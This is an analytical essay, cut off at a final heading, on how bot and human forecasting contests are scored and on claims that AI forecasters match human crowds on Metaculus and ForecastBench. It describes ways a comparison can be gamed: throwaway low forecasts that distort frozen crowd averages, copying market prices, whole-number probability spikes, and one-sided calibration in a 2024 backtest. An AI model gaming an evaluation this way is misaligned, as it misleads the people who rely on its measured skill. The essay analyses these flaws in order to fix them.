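Suppose the organiser of the contest about the bill freezes the average of all ten forecasts at noon, then scores the forecasts in place that evening. If the bot reports 1% at noon and 70% in the afternoon, the frozen average falls to 45.1%, as it did with the throwaway account. The bot's expected Brier lead is then 0.0620 instead of 0.0324, even though its evening forecast is honest. The organiser could prevent this by leaving the bot out of the snapshot or also scoring its noon forecast.

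The same system can accidentally end up on both sides of a comparison. In early 2025 Metaculus entered two of its own bots in the Quarterly Cup as normal participants. Wilson and Bash say the crowd team they compared with the bots consisted of everyone in the Cup, so unless Metaculus removed them, the human baseline contained at least two bots. One, which ran on OpenAI's o1, had also finished first in the bot tournament and so was probably on the bot team too. With 617 participants in the Cup, two forecasts would rarely have moved the median much, but in a small crowd they could.

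A frozen market price can still reflect the bot's earlier trades. Rasooly and Rozzi measured lasting effects of this kind on Manifold, one of the sites that supply ForecastBench's questions. A trader who knew when ForecastBench would record prices could also move the price in a small market just before then. An organiser can make this harder by choosing the time at random and announcing it afterwards, or by averaging prices over several weeks, though an average would be more out of date.

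Hiding forecasts also doesn't make them independent if people and bots use the same models. Suppose half the members of a hidden crowd ask a chatbot about the bill and repeat its answer of 70%, while the rest forecast 50%. The frozen average is 60%. A bot built on the same model also reports 70%, even though it hasn't seen the crowd's forecasts and has no account on the site. The shared model makes the gap between the bot and the crowd look smaller whether the bot is right or wrong. If 70% is correct, the bot's expected Brier score is better than the crowd's by 0.01, compared with 0.04 if nobody in the crowd had used the chatbot and all had forecast 50%. If 50% is correct, the bot's score is worse by 0.03 instead of 0.04.

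### Bots that check other markets

Metaculus can hide its own crowd forecast but not the prices on other sites, and its 2024 rules let bots use those prices. It tried to limit the benefit of doing so by favouring questions that weren't found elsewhere.

Some developers have used this freedom. ManticAI, the startup whose bot won the early 2025 tournament (not counting Metaculus' own bots), listed "external forecasts" among the bot's main sources of data, along with news, Wikipedia and financial figures. That doesn't show how much those forecasts helped. A bot could also retrieve a market price by accident, if a news article in its search results quotes one.

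After the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus surveyed the developers and compared their answers with their bots' average spot Peer scores. Bots that checked similar Metaculus questions or prediction markets tended to score somewhat higher (r = 0.34 across 41 bots, p = 0.031). Taken at face value, that correlation would account for about 12% of the variation in the bots' scores.

The result is weaker than its p-value makes it look, because Metaculus tested 33 features of the bots. Even if none of them were related to performance, one or two would be expected to have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. Four did, including the use of web scraping and the number of hours spent on development. After correction for the number of tests, the finding about markets had a q-value of 0.323, which means, roughly, that we should expect up to about a third of the four results to be false. Metaculus counts a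 result as significant only if its q-value is below 0.05, and none of the 33 met that standard.

The survey also didn't distinguish between ways of checking a market. One bot might copy the current price for the same event, while another might read about a related event to improve its own estimate. Developers who build a market search may also put more work into the rest of their bot. A better test would run the same bot twice on each question, once with access to markets and once without.

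In an earlier survey, 34% of the prize-winning developers from the fall of 2025 said their bots looked up similar questions that had already resolved, while none of the other developers said so. The survey had few respondents, and the practice made little difference among the winners. A resolved question can help a bot estimate how often such events happen, but it doesn't supply another crowd's current forecast.

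An organiser who wants to measure what a bot adds to existing forecasts can show the bot the current prices and score it against them. To measure how well the bot forecasts alone, the organiser has to block forecasting sites from the bot's searches and check its search records for prices quoted elsewhere. People in the comparison group should face the same rule, because they can look up prices too.

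### What the separations cost

With a 90-minute window, a bot's results depend heavily on its reliability. In spring 2026 the average Metaculus bot answered 307 of the tournament's 327 questions. Service outages and badly formatted answers caused some of the misses. The bot developer Jan Flatley-Feldman estimated that missing ten questions had lost him about 150 points, more than twice the gap between fifth and sixth place in the spring results.

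The bot tournaments use short windows and don't require bots to update their forecasts, so they also can't show whether a bot would respond sensibly to two months of news. Metaculus tests that in a separate contest, Market Pulse, where bots have to keep their forecasts current while a question is open. Few people could answer a new question every two hours, day and night, so comparisons with humans need longer windows and usually cover far fewer questions.

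A frozen baseline becomes easier to beat as it ages. If a bot answered the Metaculus Cup question in late August and an organiser compared its answer with the crowd forecast from 28 June, the bot would have eight more weeks of news than the crowd had. The fair comparison is with the crowd's forecast at the time the bot answered, but by then the crowd may have seen and copied the bot's earlier forecasts.

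Old crowd forecasts can also mislead developers who use them as a target. Metaculus tuned a prompt for GPT-4.1 to bring its forecasts closer to the Community Prediction. The tuned prompt did better than the original on that measure, but in the live fall 2025 tournament it averaged 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the original. Metaculus lists stale crowd forecasts among the possible explanations, none of which it has tested.

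Hiding the crowd forecast also makes the site less useful to readers. Someone who visited the Metaculus Cup question in its first five days would have found no crowd forecast, and on a question about an event later that week, the forecast might appear too late to be useful. Forecasters also can't use the crowd forecast to notice that they have misread a question. In 2024 one of Metaculus' own bots gave a 99% chance that Tim Walz would stop being the Democratic candidate for vice-president by 1 October, because it had failed to infer from its news sources that he was already the candidate. A benchmark should count that mistake in full, but anyone relying on the bot for advice would want it to check other people's forecasts first.

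## What the crowd baseline measures as bots join it

A bot's lead over "the human crowd" can grow or shrink when other bots' forecasts are added to that crowd, even if neither the bot nor the people change their forecasts. The calculations below follow from simple assumptions about forecasters' errors and don't measure any real platform's crowd.

### Metaculus' rule on bots

As of late October 2025, the general FAQ on Metaculus still said, "By default, bots are not included in any aggregations." Where Metaculus makes an exception, the question's sidebar shows "Include Bots".

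A month earlier, lsabor (2025), a contributor to Metaculus' public code, had proposed reversing the default so that new questions would include bots in their aggregates. A reviewer thought the code looked good but asked that nobody merge it until the product team agreed. On 17 September, lsabor suggested moving the conversation to Slack.

Whether Metaculus adopted the change is unconfirmed. The FAQ's wording suggests it hadn't by late October. But the FAQ also still said that tournaments used Relative scores, which Metaculus had replaced more than a year earlier, so its line on bots could have been out of date too. On its page for the spring 2026 bot tournament, Metaculus said it would compare bots with the "human community prediction". That fits a crowd forecast without bots, though "human" may have been only a loose name for the main site's crowd.

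The default matters across most of the site because Metaculus runs all major models on most of its open questions. Developers can also enter bots in the Metaculus Cup, which Metaculus describes as its most popular tournament for people, although bots can't win prizes there. Astral Codex Ten invited entrants in its 2026 contest to open a bot account as well as their own. If bots counted towards the crowd forecast in that contest, one person could contribute two forecasts to it.

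The default doesn't cover crowd forecasts that researchers calculate themselves. The human crowd that Wilson and Bash assembled from Cup participants may have included two of Metaculus' own bots. Only bot accounts could forecast in Metaculus' 2024 bot tournament, so any crowd forecast on those questions came from bots.

Bots are harder to remove from a market price than from a list of individual forecasts. An organiser who has the list can take out the bots and recalculate the median. In a market, people who trade after a bot are responding to a price that the bot helped to set, so deleting its orders from the record wouldn't show what price people would have reached without it. ForecastBench takes some of its baselines from Manifold, where Rasooly and Rozzi say that bots do much of the trading, so those baselines are already joint forecasts by people and bots.

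### The number of bots and their share of the crowd

Wilson and Bash counted 45 bots in Metaculus' tournament for the first quarter of 2025. Metaculus counted 96 in the second quarter, and there were 173 by spring 2026.

These numbers don't show what share of the main site's crowd forecast comes from bots. A developer can enter the bot tournament without forecasting on the main site, and the FAQ says the crowd forecast excludes bots by default. Where bots are included, their share varies by question. Twenty bots make up half the crowd on a question that 20 people have answered, but about 3% if 600 people have answered.

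Timing also affects the bots' share of the Community Prediction, which gives recent forecasts more weight. In the spring 2026 Cup, Metaculus ran a side contest in which all the bots shared one foundation and forecast the Cup questions every day. If a platform counted bots like these, a few of them could outweigh a larger number of people who had each answered once, weeks earlier. Calculating the bots' real share would require the age of every forecast on a question as well as the inclusion setting.

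### A model of a mixed crowd

Suppose the average human forecast typically misses the true probability by about 14 percentage points, and all the bots report the same forecast, which typically misses by about 17 points. The average squared misses are 0.02 and 0.03. These are excess errors, the part of the expected Brier score that a forecaster who knew the true probability would avoid. Suppose also that neither group tends to forecast too high or too low, and that the people's errors are unrelated to the bots' error.

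If bots make up a share b of a plain average, the crowd's excess error is

(1 − b)² × 0.02 + b² × 0.03

The table shows how this changes as bots join. It also shows the expected Brier lead over the crowd for one of the identical bots and for a better bot that has an excess error of 0.010 and is not in the crowd.

| Share of bots | Crowd's excess error | Lead of one of the identical bots | Lead of the better bot |
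|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.020 | −0.010 | +0.010 |
| 20% | 0.014 | −0.016 | +0.004 |
| 40% | 0.012 | −0.018 | +0.002 |
| 60% | 0.014 | −0.016 | +0.004 |
| 80% | 0.020 | −0.010 | +0.010 |
| 100% | 0.030 | 0 | +0.020 |

The bots are less accurate than the people, but adding some improves the crowd because their mistakes differ from the people's and partly cancel them. The crowd is hardest to beat when 40% of it is bots. Beyond that, adding more bots makes the crowd less accurate because the error they share doesn't average out.

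A crowd that is 80% bots is exactly as accurate as one with no bots, but the bots contribute 96% of its excess error. A bot's 0.010 lead over this crowd is therefore mostly evidence that it is better than other bots. If the crowd consists entirely of identical bots, each bot's lead is exactly zero because it is being compared with copies of itself.

The better bot's forecasts are equally good in every row, yet its lead ranges from 0.002 to 0.020. A chart of that lead over several years could seem to show progress stalling and then speeding up, even though only the crowd's membership had changed.

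Bots in the crowd also shrink a bot's measured advantage when the bot is right and the people are wrong. Suppose the people put the bill's chance at 50%, the bots put it at 70%, and 70% is correct. A bot's expected Brier lead over the people alone is 0.04. Against a crowd with 40% bots, the lead is 0.0144, and against one with 80% bots, it is 0.0016.

A median would change more abruptly than this average. Once identical bots hold more than half of the weight, the median is their forecast, whatever the people predict. The crowd's excess error would reach 0.030 just after the bots' share passed 50%. On Metaculus, this would apply to yes-or-no questions, while numeric questions would follow the average more closely.

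The model rests on the pessimistic assumption that all bots make the same mistake. If a third of each bot's excess error were unique to that bot and averaged out across many bots, a crowd of bots alone would have an excess error of 0.020, the same as the people. An equal mix of people and bots would then have an excess error of 0.010. In explaining the wisdom of crowds, Metaculus' FAQ similarly says that people's biases generally balance out "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way".

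### Why adding more bots can make a team worse

After the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared bot teams of different sizes with its team of ten Pros. It used the same ranking from which it had picked the top ten bots, and combined the best two, the best three and so on. The top bot alone had a head-to-head score of −4.51, where zero means matching the Pros. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The team of four scored highest, but the differences between these small teams were too noisy to show which size was best.

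The teams' scores fell as membership grew beyond ten, then levelled off at around 50 members. The median forecast of all 173 bots was clearly worse than that of the top ten, which scored −1.25.

Metaculus' explanation is that the larger teams included less skilled bots. Shared errors could also explain why a large team gains so little from its size. This comparison doesn't separate the two effects because Metaculus always added bots in order of rank, so average skill fell as teams grew. A better test of size alone would draw random teams of different sizes from bots with similar records.

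The result doesn't contradict the model, in which every bot is equally good and the people supply different information, but it suggests that a platform should be selective about which bots it counts. Many of Metaculus' own bots exist to compare AI models, so they use a simple, fixed prompt. Metaculus also leaves an AI model's forecasts out of its model rankings once a year has passed since that model's first forecast, because models tend to forecast worse as their training data ages. A crowd forecast that counted every bot account could still include those forecasts.

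A crowd made up only of bots can also make a bot look much stronger than a comparison with people would. The winner of the spring tournament averaged a Peer score of +18.9 per question against the other bots, while the top bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team. Part of this gap comes from the Peer score's easier baseline. Peer scores among bots also can't show progress that all the bots share, because if every bot's log score improved by the same amount, their Peer scores would not change.

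### People who use AI to forecast

Leaving out bot accounts doesn't keep AI out of the crowd. Metaculus's competition rules let people use AI tools without disclosing it.

Suppose the crowd in the model has no bot accounts, so the platform would still describe it as human, but everyone gives a chatbot's answer a weight of 40% and their own view a weight of 60%. If the chatbot makes the same errors as the bots, the average forecast is the same as in a crowd with 40% bots, and its excess error is 0.012.

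If the platform then added bots until they made up 40% of accounts, the AI's total weight would rise to 64% and the excess error from 0.012 to 0.015. So a trial run before people started using chatbots might show that bots improve the crowd forecast, while the same trial a few years later might show that they make it worse.

People can make some of the same errors as the bots without copying a chatbot, for example by reading the same AI-written summaries. If the people's average error and the bots' error had a correlation of 0.5, a 40% share of bots would cut the excess error from 0.020 to only 0.018, compared with 0.012 if the errors were uncorrelated. Above a correlation of about 0.82, adding these bots wouldn't improve the crowd's accuracy.

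Metaculus has given its forecasters shared AI tools. Its FAQ describes Community Insights, in which GPT-4 summarises the comments, recent predictions and current crowd forecast on questions with many comments. Another tool uses a machine-learning model to choose news articles for each question. These tools may well make individual forecasters better informed, but if a summary leaves out an important argument, everyone who relies on the summary may miss it.

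The side contest in the spring Cup shows how hard it can be to label a forecast as human or AI. People earned prizes by linking questions whose outcomes they thought were related. Each person's bot used those links to forecast, so the forecasts from these bot accounts were partly based on human judgement.

People also influence what bots forecast, since some of the bots surveyed for Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* check other crowd forecasts or market prices. A bot that only repeats the human crowd makes the same errors, so including it increases the number of forecasters without making the crowd's forecast more accurate.

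*The Copier Line* examined this problem on ForecastBench. Of 527 forecasters who saw the market price, 442 scored worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it. They could still improve a combined forecast, because in the model less accurate bots help when their errors are different enough. The scores alone don't show how much information these forecasters added to the price.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment says it is "entirely unexplored" whether the top-ranked systems forecast independently or just combine market prices. The company sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial reason to question the bots' results. "Entirely" seems too strong, because ForecastBench has tested models with and without the market price in the prompt. But the criticism is reasonable for systems that can search the web.

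### Publishing human and mixed forecasts

The best reason to count bots is that people who read a crowd forecast usually want the most accurate number available. In the model, bots help most on questions that few people have answered. If the people's average on such a question has an excess error of 0.06, the most accurate crowd is two thirds bots, which cuts the excess error to 0.02. On a popular question where the people's excess error is 0.01, the most accurate crowd is a quarter bots, and the excess error falls only to 0.0075.

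The Cup results give some support to this. Metaculus reports that one of its own bots ranked 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Cup. Among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three quarters of the questions, it also ranked 33rd, below the middle. Much of its high overall rank may therefore come from answering more questions than most people did. A bot like this would probably add most on questions that the regular forecasters skip.

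A platform can test this on its own questions by calculating the crowd forecast with and without bots at the same moments. A comment on *Wisdom of the Crowd vs the Best of the Best* suggests a similar test for the best human forecasters. It would fix the ranking method in advance, then compare the best forecasters with the full crowd and with the crowd without them. The commenter also warns that much of the crowd's advantage may come from recency weighting, because the best forecasters' predictions may be out of date. Bots that forecast every day could likewise make the crowd look better simply because their forecasts are newer, so a fair test would compare human and bot forecasts of similar age.

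A separate human record is useful because a benchmark needs a baseline that keeps the same meaning over time. ForecastBench shows how a moving reference point can mislead, although its reference point moved for a different reason. According to *The Copier Line*, the adjusted score of ForecastBench's superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, has been the same since July 2024. But their published index fell by 4.7 points in four months because the number ForecastBench uses to rescale scores had risen by 36.9%. A reader looking only at the index might think the superforecasters had become worse.

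A separate record of human forecasts also makes it easier to notice an error that many bots share. If people forecast 50% and bots forecast 70%, a combined forecast of 58% hides the disagreement, while separate forecasts let a reader ask what one group knows or has missed.

Platforms can serve both aims by publishing both forecasts. Metaculus calculated two forecasts from the same users until November 2024, when it retired the Metaculus Prediction, which used a model to calibrate and weight each user. On questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction had a Brier score of 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the Community Prediction.

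If a platform publishes a plain average of people's forecasts and another of people's and bots' forecasts combined, readers who know the bots' share can calculate the bots' average. For example, if the people's average is 50%, the combined average is 58% and bots make 40% of the forecasts, the bots' average is (0.58 − 0.6 × 0.5)/0.4, or 70%. Readers can't do this with medians, so a platform that uses medians would also need to publish the bots' forecast.

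Showing both forecasts from the start would weaken the human record, because people could copy the mixed forecast. If everyone in the example moved halfway from 50% to 58%, the human average would become 54%, even though it includes no bots. For a benchmark, the platform could record the human forecasts during the hidden period and show the mixed forecast only afterwards. People could then use the bots' forecasts to update their own without changing the earlier record. To find out how far that record already depends on AI, the platform could also ask people which tools they used and compare the forecasts of chatbot users with those of everyone else.

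## Claims that AI forecasters match or beat human crowds

By the autumn of 2026, some writers considered it nearly settled that AI could match human forecasters. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* says AI models are "already on a par" with the best superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* goes further, saying that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on ordinary forecasting questions. Writers usually cite the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup and a July announcement about ForecastBench as evidence. Metaculus' matches between bots and Pros get less attention but control for more factors.

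The table lists seven checks for any claim of this kind, with the direction in which a failure usually biases the result.

| Check | Usual bias if the claim fails it |
|---|---|
| Did the AI see the crowd forecast or a market price? | Makes the AI look about as good as the crowd, even if it added nothing |
| Did the crowd include the AI or similar bots? | Usually shrinks the gap between the AI and the crowd, whichever is ahead |
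| Did the people use AI? | Understates the AI's standing against unaided people |
| When did each side forecast? | Favours whichever side forecast later |
| Who was in the comparison pool? | Favours the AI if the pool is weak |
| Which questions did each side answer? | Favours the AI on questions that reward looking up data, and favours whoever answers most if points add up |
| How wide is the uncertainty? | No fixed direction, but people often mistake a small sample for a tie |

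An AI that only matches people who use AI tools may forecast much better than people who don't, so a failed check doesn't mean that the AI is worse than it seems.

### Bots against Metaculus' Pros

Metaculus has compared a team of leading bots with a team of its Pro forecasters in six tournaments. The table shows the bot team's average head-to-head score per question, where a negative score means the Pros did better.

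| Tournament | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 |

The first five results come from Metaculus. The summer score comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and its interval is estimated from his p-value of 0.935. If the Pros gave the actual outcome of a yes-or-no question a 60% chance, a score of −20.03 on that question would mean that the bots gave it 49%, and −1.25 would mean just over 59%.

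The bots clearly improved, but by somewhat less than the table suggests. The 2024 tournaments had only yes-or-no questions. Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions in early 2025, and the bots did badly on them, averaging −32.9 on multiple choice in the second quarter, as Metaculus reported at the time. On yes-or-no questions alone, the bot team went from −14.8 in that quarter to −2.51 in spring 2026. That gain of 12.3 points is about two thirds the size of the improvement in the overall score.

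#### Why the 2026 results don't show a tie

Neither of the 2026 differences is statistically significant. If the teams had been equally good in spring, the Pros would still have finished at least 1.25 points ahead about a quarter of the time (one-sided p = 0.247). But a 99-question tournament can easily miss a real difference. Judging by how much the spring scores varied, if the Pros were truly 2 points better per question, they would get a significant lead only about 29% of the time. With a gap of 1.25 points, the 95% interval would exclude zero only after roughly 800 questions. Metaculus also warns readers not to interpret the spring result as a tie.

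The interval is more informative than the p-value. It shows that a Pro lead of more than about 5 points is unlikely, a strong result given that the lead was 20 points a year earlier. To show that two teams are equally good for practical purposes, an organiser would choose a margin in advance, say 3 points, and check that the whole interval fell inside it. The spring result would fail that test because its interval extends to about 5 points.

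The summer result would fail it by more. Its score is closer to zero than the spring score, but its interval is about 70% wider, so it is weaker evidence of equality. Wilson also found no significant change between the two seasons (p = 0.784). Combining the two results, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a score of about −1.0 and an interval from −4.1 to 2.1.

The Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. If each team had an even chance of winning each question, a split that lopsided would happen only about 1% of the time. Still, winning more often doesn't show that the Pros forecast better. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 90% while another says 95%. The second outscores the first whenever the event happens, nine times out of ten, but her average head-to-head score is −2.1 because she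 loses heavily when it doesn't.

#### Individual Pros and individual bots

Metaculus also ranked the Pros and bots individually. In spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. In summer, only four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places.

These rankings add up each forecaster's points, so they penalise missed questions. A bot called Preseen-Chestnut came 15th in spring after answering 71 of the 99 questions. Its average of 23.2 points per question was the fifth highest among the top 20, ahead of six of the Pros. The interval around that average runs from 11 to 35, so the bot may have been lucky on the questions it answered. Still, the finding that nine of ten Pros beat every bot partly reflects how reliably each forecaster answered the questions.

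The choice of bots matters even more. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, while a team of the top ten scored −0.26. Because the near-parity was achieved by a small team of the best bots, it is weak evidence of how a typical bot would perform.

#### How well the comparison holds up

This result passes more checks than the other main results. Both teams answered the same questions before anyone knew the outcomes, and Metaculus kept their forecasts separate and picked the bot team using other questions.

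Most of the remaining problems favour the bots. They had fresher news, and they have a technical advantage on numeric questions, where they scored +3.47 in spring. When the answer had to be a whole number, some developers' bots put all their probability on whole numbers, which raises a score without showing any insight into the question. A person would have to draw a spike at each whole number by hand on a web page. Metaculus reclassifies such questions when it notices the problem.

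The Pros had access to AI tools, which may have biased the comparison in the other direction, against the bots. Those whom Metaculus asked in 2025 said that learning to work as a team had helped them more than the tools had. However, Metaculus cites a trial with 991 participants in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved people's accuracy by 24% to 28%. If AI helps Pros even a fraction as much, the bots would compare better with unaided Pros than these scores suggest.

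The spring result's interval is less than half as wide as the one from mid-2025, with nearly the same number of questions, so the two teams' forecasts had become much more alike. This could be because the bots improved or because the Pros consulted the same models as the bots. The interval widened again in summer, so the narrowing may mean nothing.

### Peer scores from different pools

The winner of the spring bot tournament averaged a Peer score of 18.9. The Community Prediction averaged 12.9 in Metaculus's report on the second quarter of 2025 and 14.8 in its spring 2026 report. These scores don't show that the best bot beats the crowd by 4 to 6 points.

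The bot's score compares it with other bots, while the Community Prediction's compares it with Metaculus users. Suppose a forecaster gives the actual outcome a 70% chance. If the geometric mean of the other forecasts in her pool is 60%, she scores +15.4. If it is 57%, she scores +20.5. The same forecast scores about 5 points more against a slightly worse pool, which is about the size of the apparent lead.

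The bot pool also includes bots that Metaculus runs on older models. A single very bad forecast raises everyone else's score, just as one from a throwaway account would.

The two averages also cover different questions, and only the bots' average is a spot score. Metaculus acknowledges that bots are not "the average Metaculus user" but calls the Community Prediction's average "a decent comparison point". That is too generous, because neither average measures how the two pools compare.

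Even the rise from 12.9 to 14.8 is ambiguous. The Community Prediction may have become more accurate, or the average user less so.

A pool of competitors can change a lot in a year. Metaculus's bot based on GPT-4o came 4th of 55 in the third quarter of 2024, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96. The bot changed little in that time apart from a different news source, small prompt changes and model updates, so most of the fall probably came from better competitors.

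A forecaster who belongs to both pools provides a way to compare them. If the same bot averages +20 in one pool and +12 in another on the same questions, the first pool is 8 points weaker. Metaculus uses a related idea on its continuous leaderboard, where it sets GPT-4o's skill to zero and measures other models and people relative to it. In May 2026 the best model on that leaderboard was about 16 points behind the Pros, and a straight-line projection from past results showed models catching up around June 2027. This is consistent with the spring result of −1.25 because the leaderboard tests single models with a simple standard prompt, while the tournament team combined ten bots that their developers had spent months improving.

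### The summer 2026 Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth, according to the Hindustan Times. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

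The newspaper said only that the scoring rewarded those who were closest to the true answer for longest, which fits Metaculus' usual ranking by total Peer score. If Metaculus used that ranking, the results depend on judgement, but also on answering many questions and keeping the forecasts up to date, which bots can do easily. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. One bot read election results in Amharic to answer one Cup question, and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans to answer another.

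Metaculus' own simple bots did well in 2025 mainly by outranking people who answered fewer questions, as in the spring 2026 Cup. In the summer 2025 Cup, the best bot came 37th of 551 entrants, but 37th of the 51 who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions. In the fall Cup, the equivalent bot came 23rd of 539 entrants and 23rd of the 42 who forecast that often.

#### Whether the crowd was visible

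Competitors could probably see the crowd forecast for most of the 2026 Cup, as in 2025. The exact timing is unconfirmed, and so is whether the crowd forecast included bots.

Forecasters in the Cup can see the crowd's forecast, which helps anyone who follows it, and a bot can follow it every hour. The results therefore can't show how well the AIs would have done alone. Winning the Cup also doesn't show that a bot beat the crowd, because the ranking compares the bot with individuals, and the Community Prediction usually outscores almost all of them. A claim about crowds would require publishing the Community Prediction's score on the same questions, preferably calculated without bots.

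#### How much a ranking can change

De Neufville's article includes the standings on 20 August.

| Place on 20 August | Entrant | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | laertes (bot) | 660.6 |
| 2 | benshindel | 620.6 |
| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus | 587.6 |
| 4 | cassi (bot) | 556.7 |
| 5 | manticAI (bot) | 533.0 |

At that point the best AI led the best person by 40 points. A single question can make that much difference, since someone who forecast 90% throughout earns 40.5 points more than someone who forecast 60% if the event happens. Sixteen days later, FutureSearch, which isn't in the table, had finished fifth, so at least one of these three bots had dropped out of the top five. Preseen had come third in the spring Cup and missed the top five in the summer.

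The spring match between bots and Pros gives a rough idea of how much luck to expect. The gap between the two teams' scores typically varied by about 18 points from question to question. If the gap between two equally skilled Cup entrants varied as much over 50 questions, luck would typically separate their totals by about 130 points. Individuals probably differ more than teams do.

The number of strong bots also matters. If ten equally skilled entrants were in contention and five were bots, bots would take both of the top two places 22% of the time.

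The Cup is therefore evidence only that several AIs now compete near the top of an open contest with hundreds of entrants, which is a big change from a year earlier. The questions were live, so the AIs couldn't have found the answers in advance. But visible forecasts, frequent updating and the large number of bots all favoured an AI win, and the best human forecasters may not have entered. Human entrants' use of AI tools probably worked against the bots. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, calls results like these "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. His caution carries extra weight because a stronger claim would serve his commercial interest.

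### Parity on ForecastBench

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. The announcement came four months before the date the institute had projected for parity in October 2025, well within the projection's margin of error.

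The institute tested whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters' median forecast. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's submissions, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. As with the Pros, these results don't show a difference, but they don't prove that there is none. The institute says the evidence fits parity better than it fits an AI lead.

#### Did the leading systems see market prices?

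Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters on the questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which no named system had done before. The institute considers this significant because such questions often need judgement about one-off events.

Every market question comes with a price from ten days before forecasts are due. The superforecasters saw that price too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Outside teams don't publish what they put in their prompts, so it is unclear how much Cassi's system relies on the price.

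*The Copier Line* calculates how much that price improves models' scores. On ForecastBench's index, where higher is better, always answering 50% scores 50 points. ForecastBench's own test models typically score 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. In August 2026, simply repeating the supplied price would have scored about 70.9, while superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6. The analysis is by a pseudonymous author and hasn't been peer-reviewed, but the data and code are public.

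These figures suggest that Cassi did more than copy the market, since even a perfect copy of the live price on the due date would have earned only about 72.3. But the traders' forecasts, as reflected in the market price, account for most of the gap between a random guess's score and the top scores. The result shows that Cassi and the superforecasters improved on a market price by similar amounts, but it doesn't show that they would forecast equally well without one.

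Giving both forecasters the market price also makes a finding of parity more likely, even if one is better. Suppose each forecaster averages their own view with the price, and their mistakes are unrelated to the market's. The expected difference between their Brier scores is then a quarter of what it would have been without the price.

Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is also small compared with the uncertainty. Cassi beat the market by 0.0220 in Brier score, and the superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173. The difference is 0.0047, with a margin of error of about ±0.024.

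#### A human record from 2024

The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024. Only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026, and none of them overlap with Cassi's. The comparison therefore assumes that prices were as hard to beat in 2026 as in 2024. It understates Cassi's skill if AI traders have since made prices more accurate, and overstates it if the newer questions come from thinner and less accurate markets. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

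Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are central to how they normally work. The criticism is fair, and the benchmark probably understates what a team of superforecasters can do. Good Judgment also complains that some "market" questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, mostly require looking up statistics, which would favour AIs.

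One advantage of the old human record is that it probably contains less help from AI than any made since, because chatbots were much weaker in July 2024. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which will fix the problem of age but may make it harder to tell how much of the human forecast comes from AI.

#### Questions without a market price

ForecastBench's questions about data series have no crowd forecast to copy, so they avoid the main problem with the market questions. AI systems matched the superforecasters on the data-series questions in May 2026, and 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard by July.

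This is clearer evidence that AIs can forecast well without relying on a crowd's forecasts, but it covers a narrower skill. The institute notes that language models may have an advantage on questions that depend on gathering data and calculating how often something has happened before. Parity on ForecastBench is therefore most convincing for that kind of question. For one-off events, ForecastBench shows that the best systems score in the same range as individual superforecasters who had the same starting price.

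#### The Financial Times' test on interest rates

Good Judgment also points to a Financial Times test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. By Good Judgment's account, the AI only matched the market, and it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for one forecast. The superforecasters did better, for example by staying at 100% before the September 2025 cut while the market was in the low 90s.

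An AI that relies on market prices and then matches the market hasn't shown much independent skill. The Fed meets only about eight times a year, so the test covers few decisions. Good Judgment also sells the superforecasters' work.

### The 2024 dispute and other backtests

Earlier claims of parity relied on backtests, in which an AI forecasts events that have already happened and is meant to use only information from before they happened. In 2024, Long Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety claimed that a bot called 539 had superhuman accuracy. On 177 old Metaculus questions, its Brier score was 0.0934, compared with 0.0952 for the crowd.

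According to Metaculus, critics soon found several problems. The bot's original score of 0.0999 was worse than the crowd's. It beat the crowd only after its developers applied Platt scaling, a correction that stretches or shrinks probabilities to match past results, to the bot's forecasts but not the crowd's. Its searches may also have found articles written after the event, because Google sometimes gives web pages the wrong date. The researcher Danny Halawi tried the bot on a different set of questions and couldn't reproduce the result. All these problems bias the comparison towards the AI, so the claim is now mainly of historical interest.

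In a later, more careful backtest, AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 on old ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median. Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. If leaks had affected the same share of questions and each had reduced the error by 0.2, they would have improved the average score by 0.0033, more than the system's entire lead. The developers said that their live test on 64 open markets was too small to show whether the system or the market was more accurate.

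### Who is making the claims

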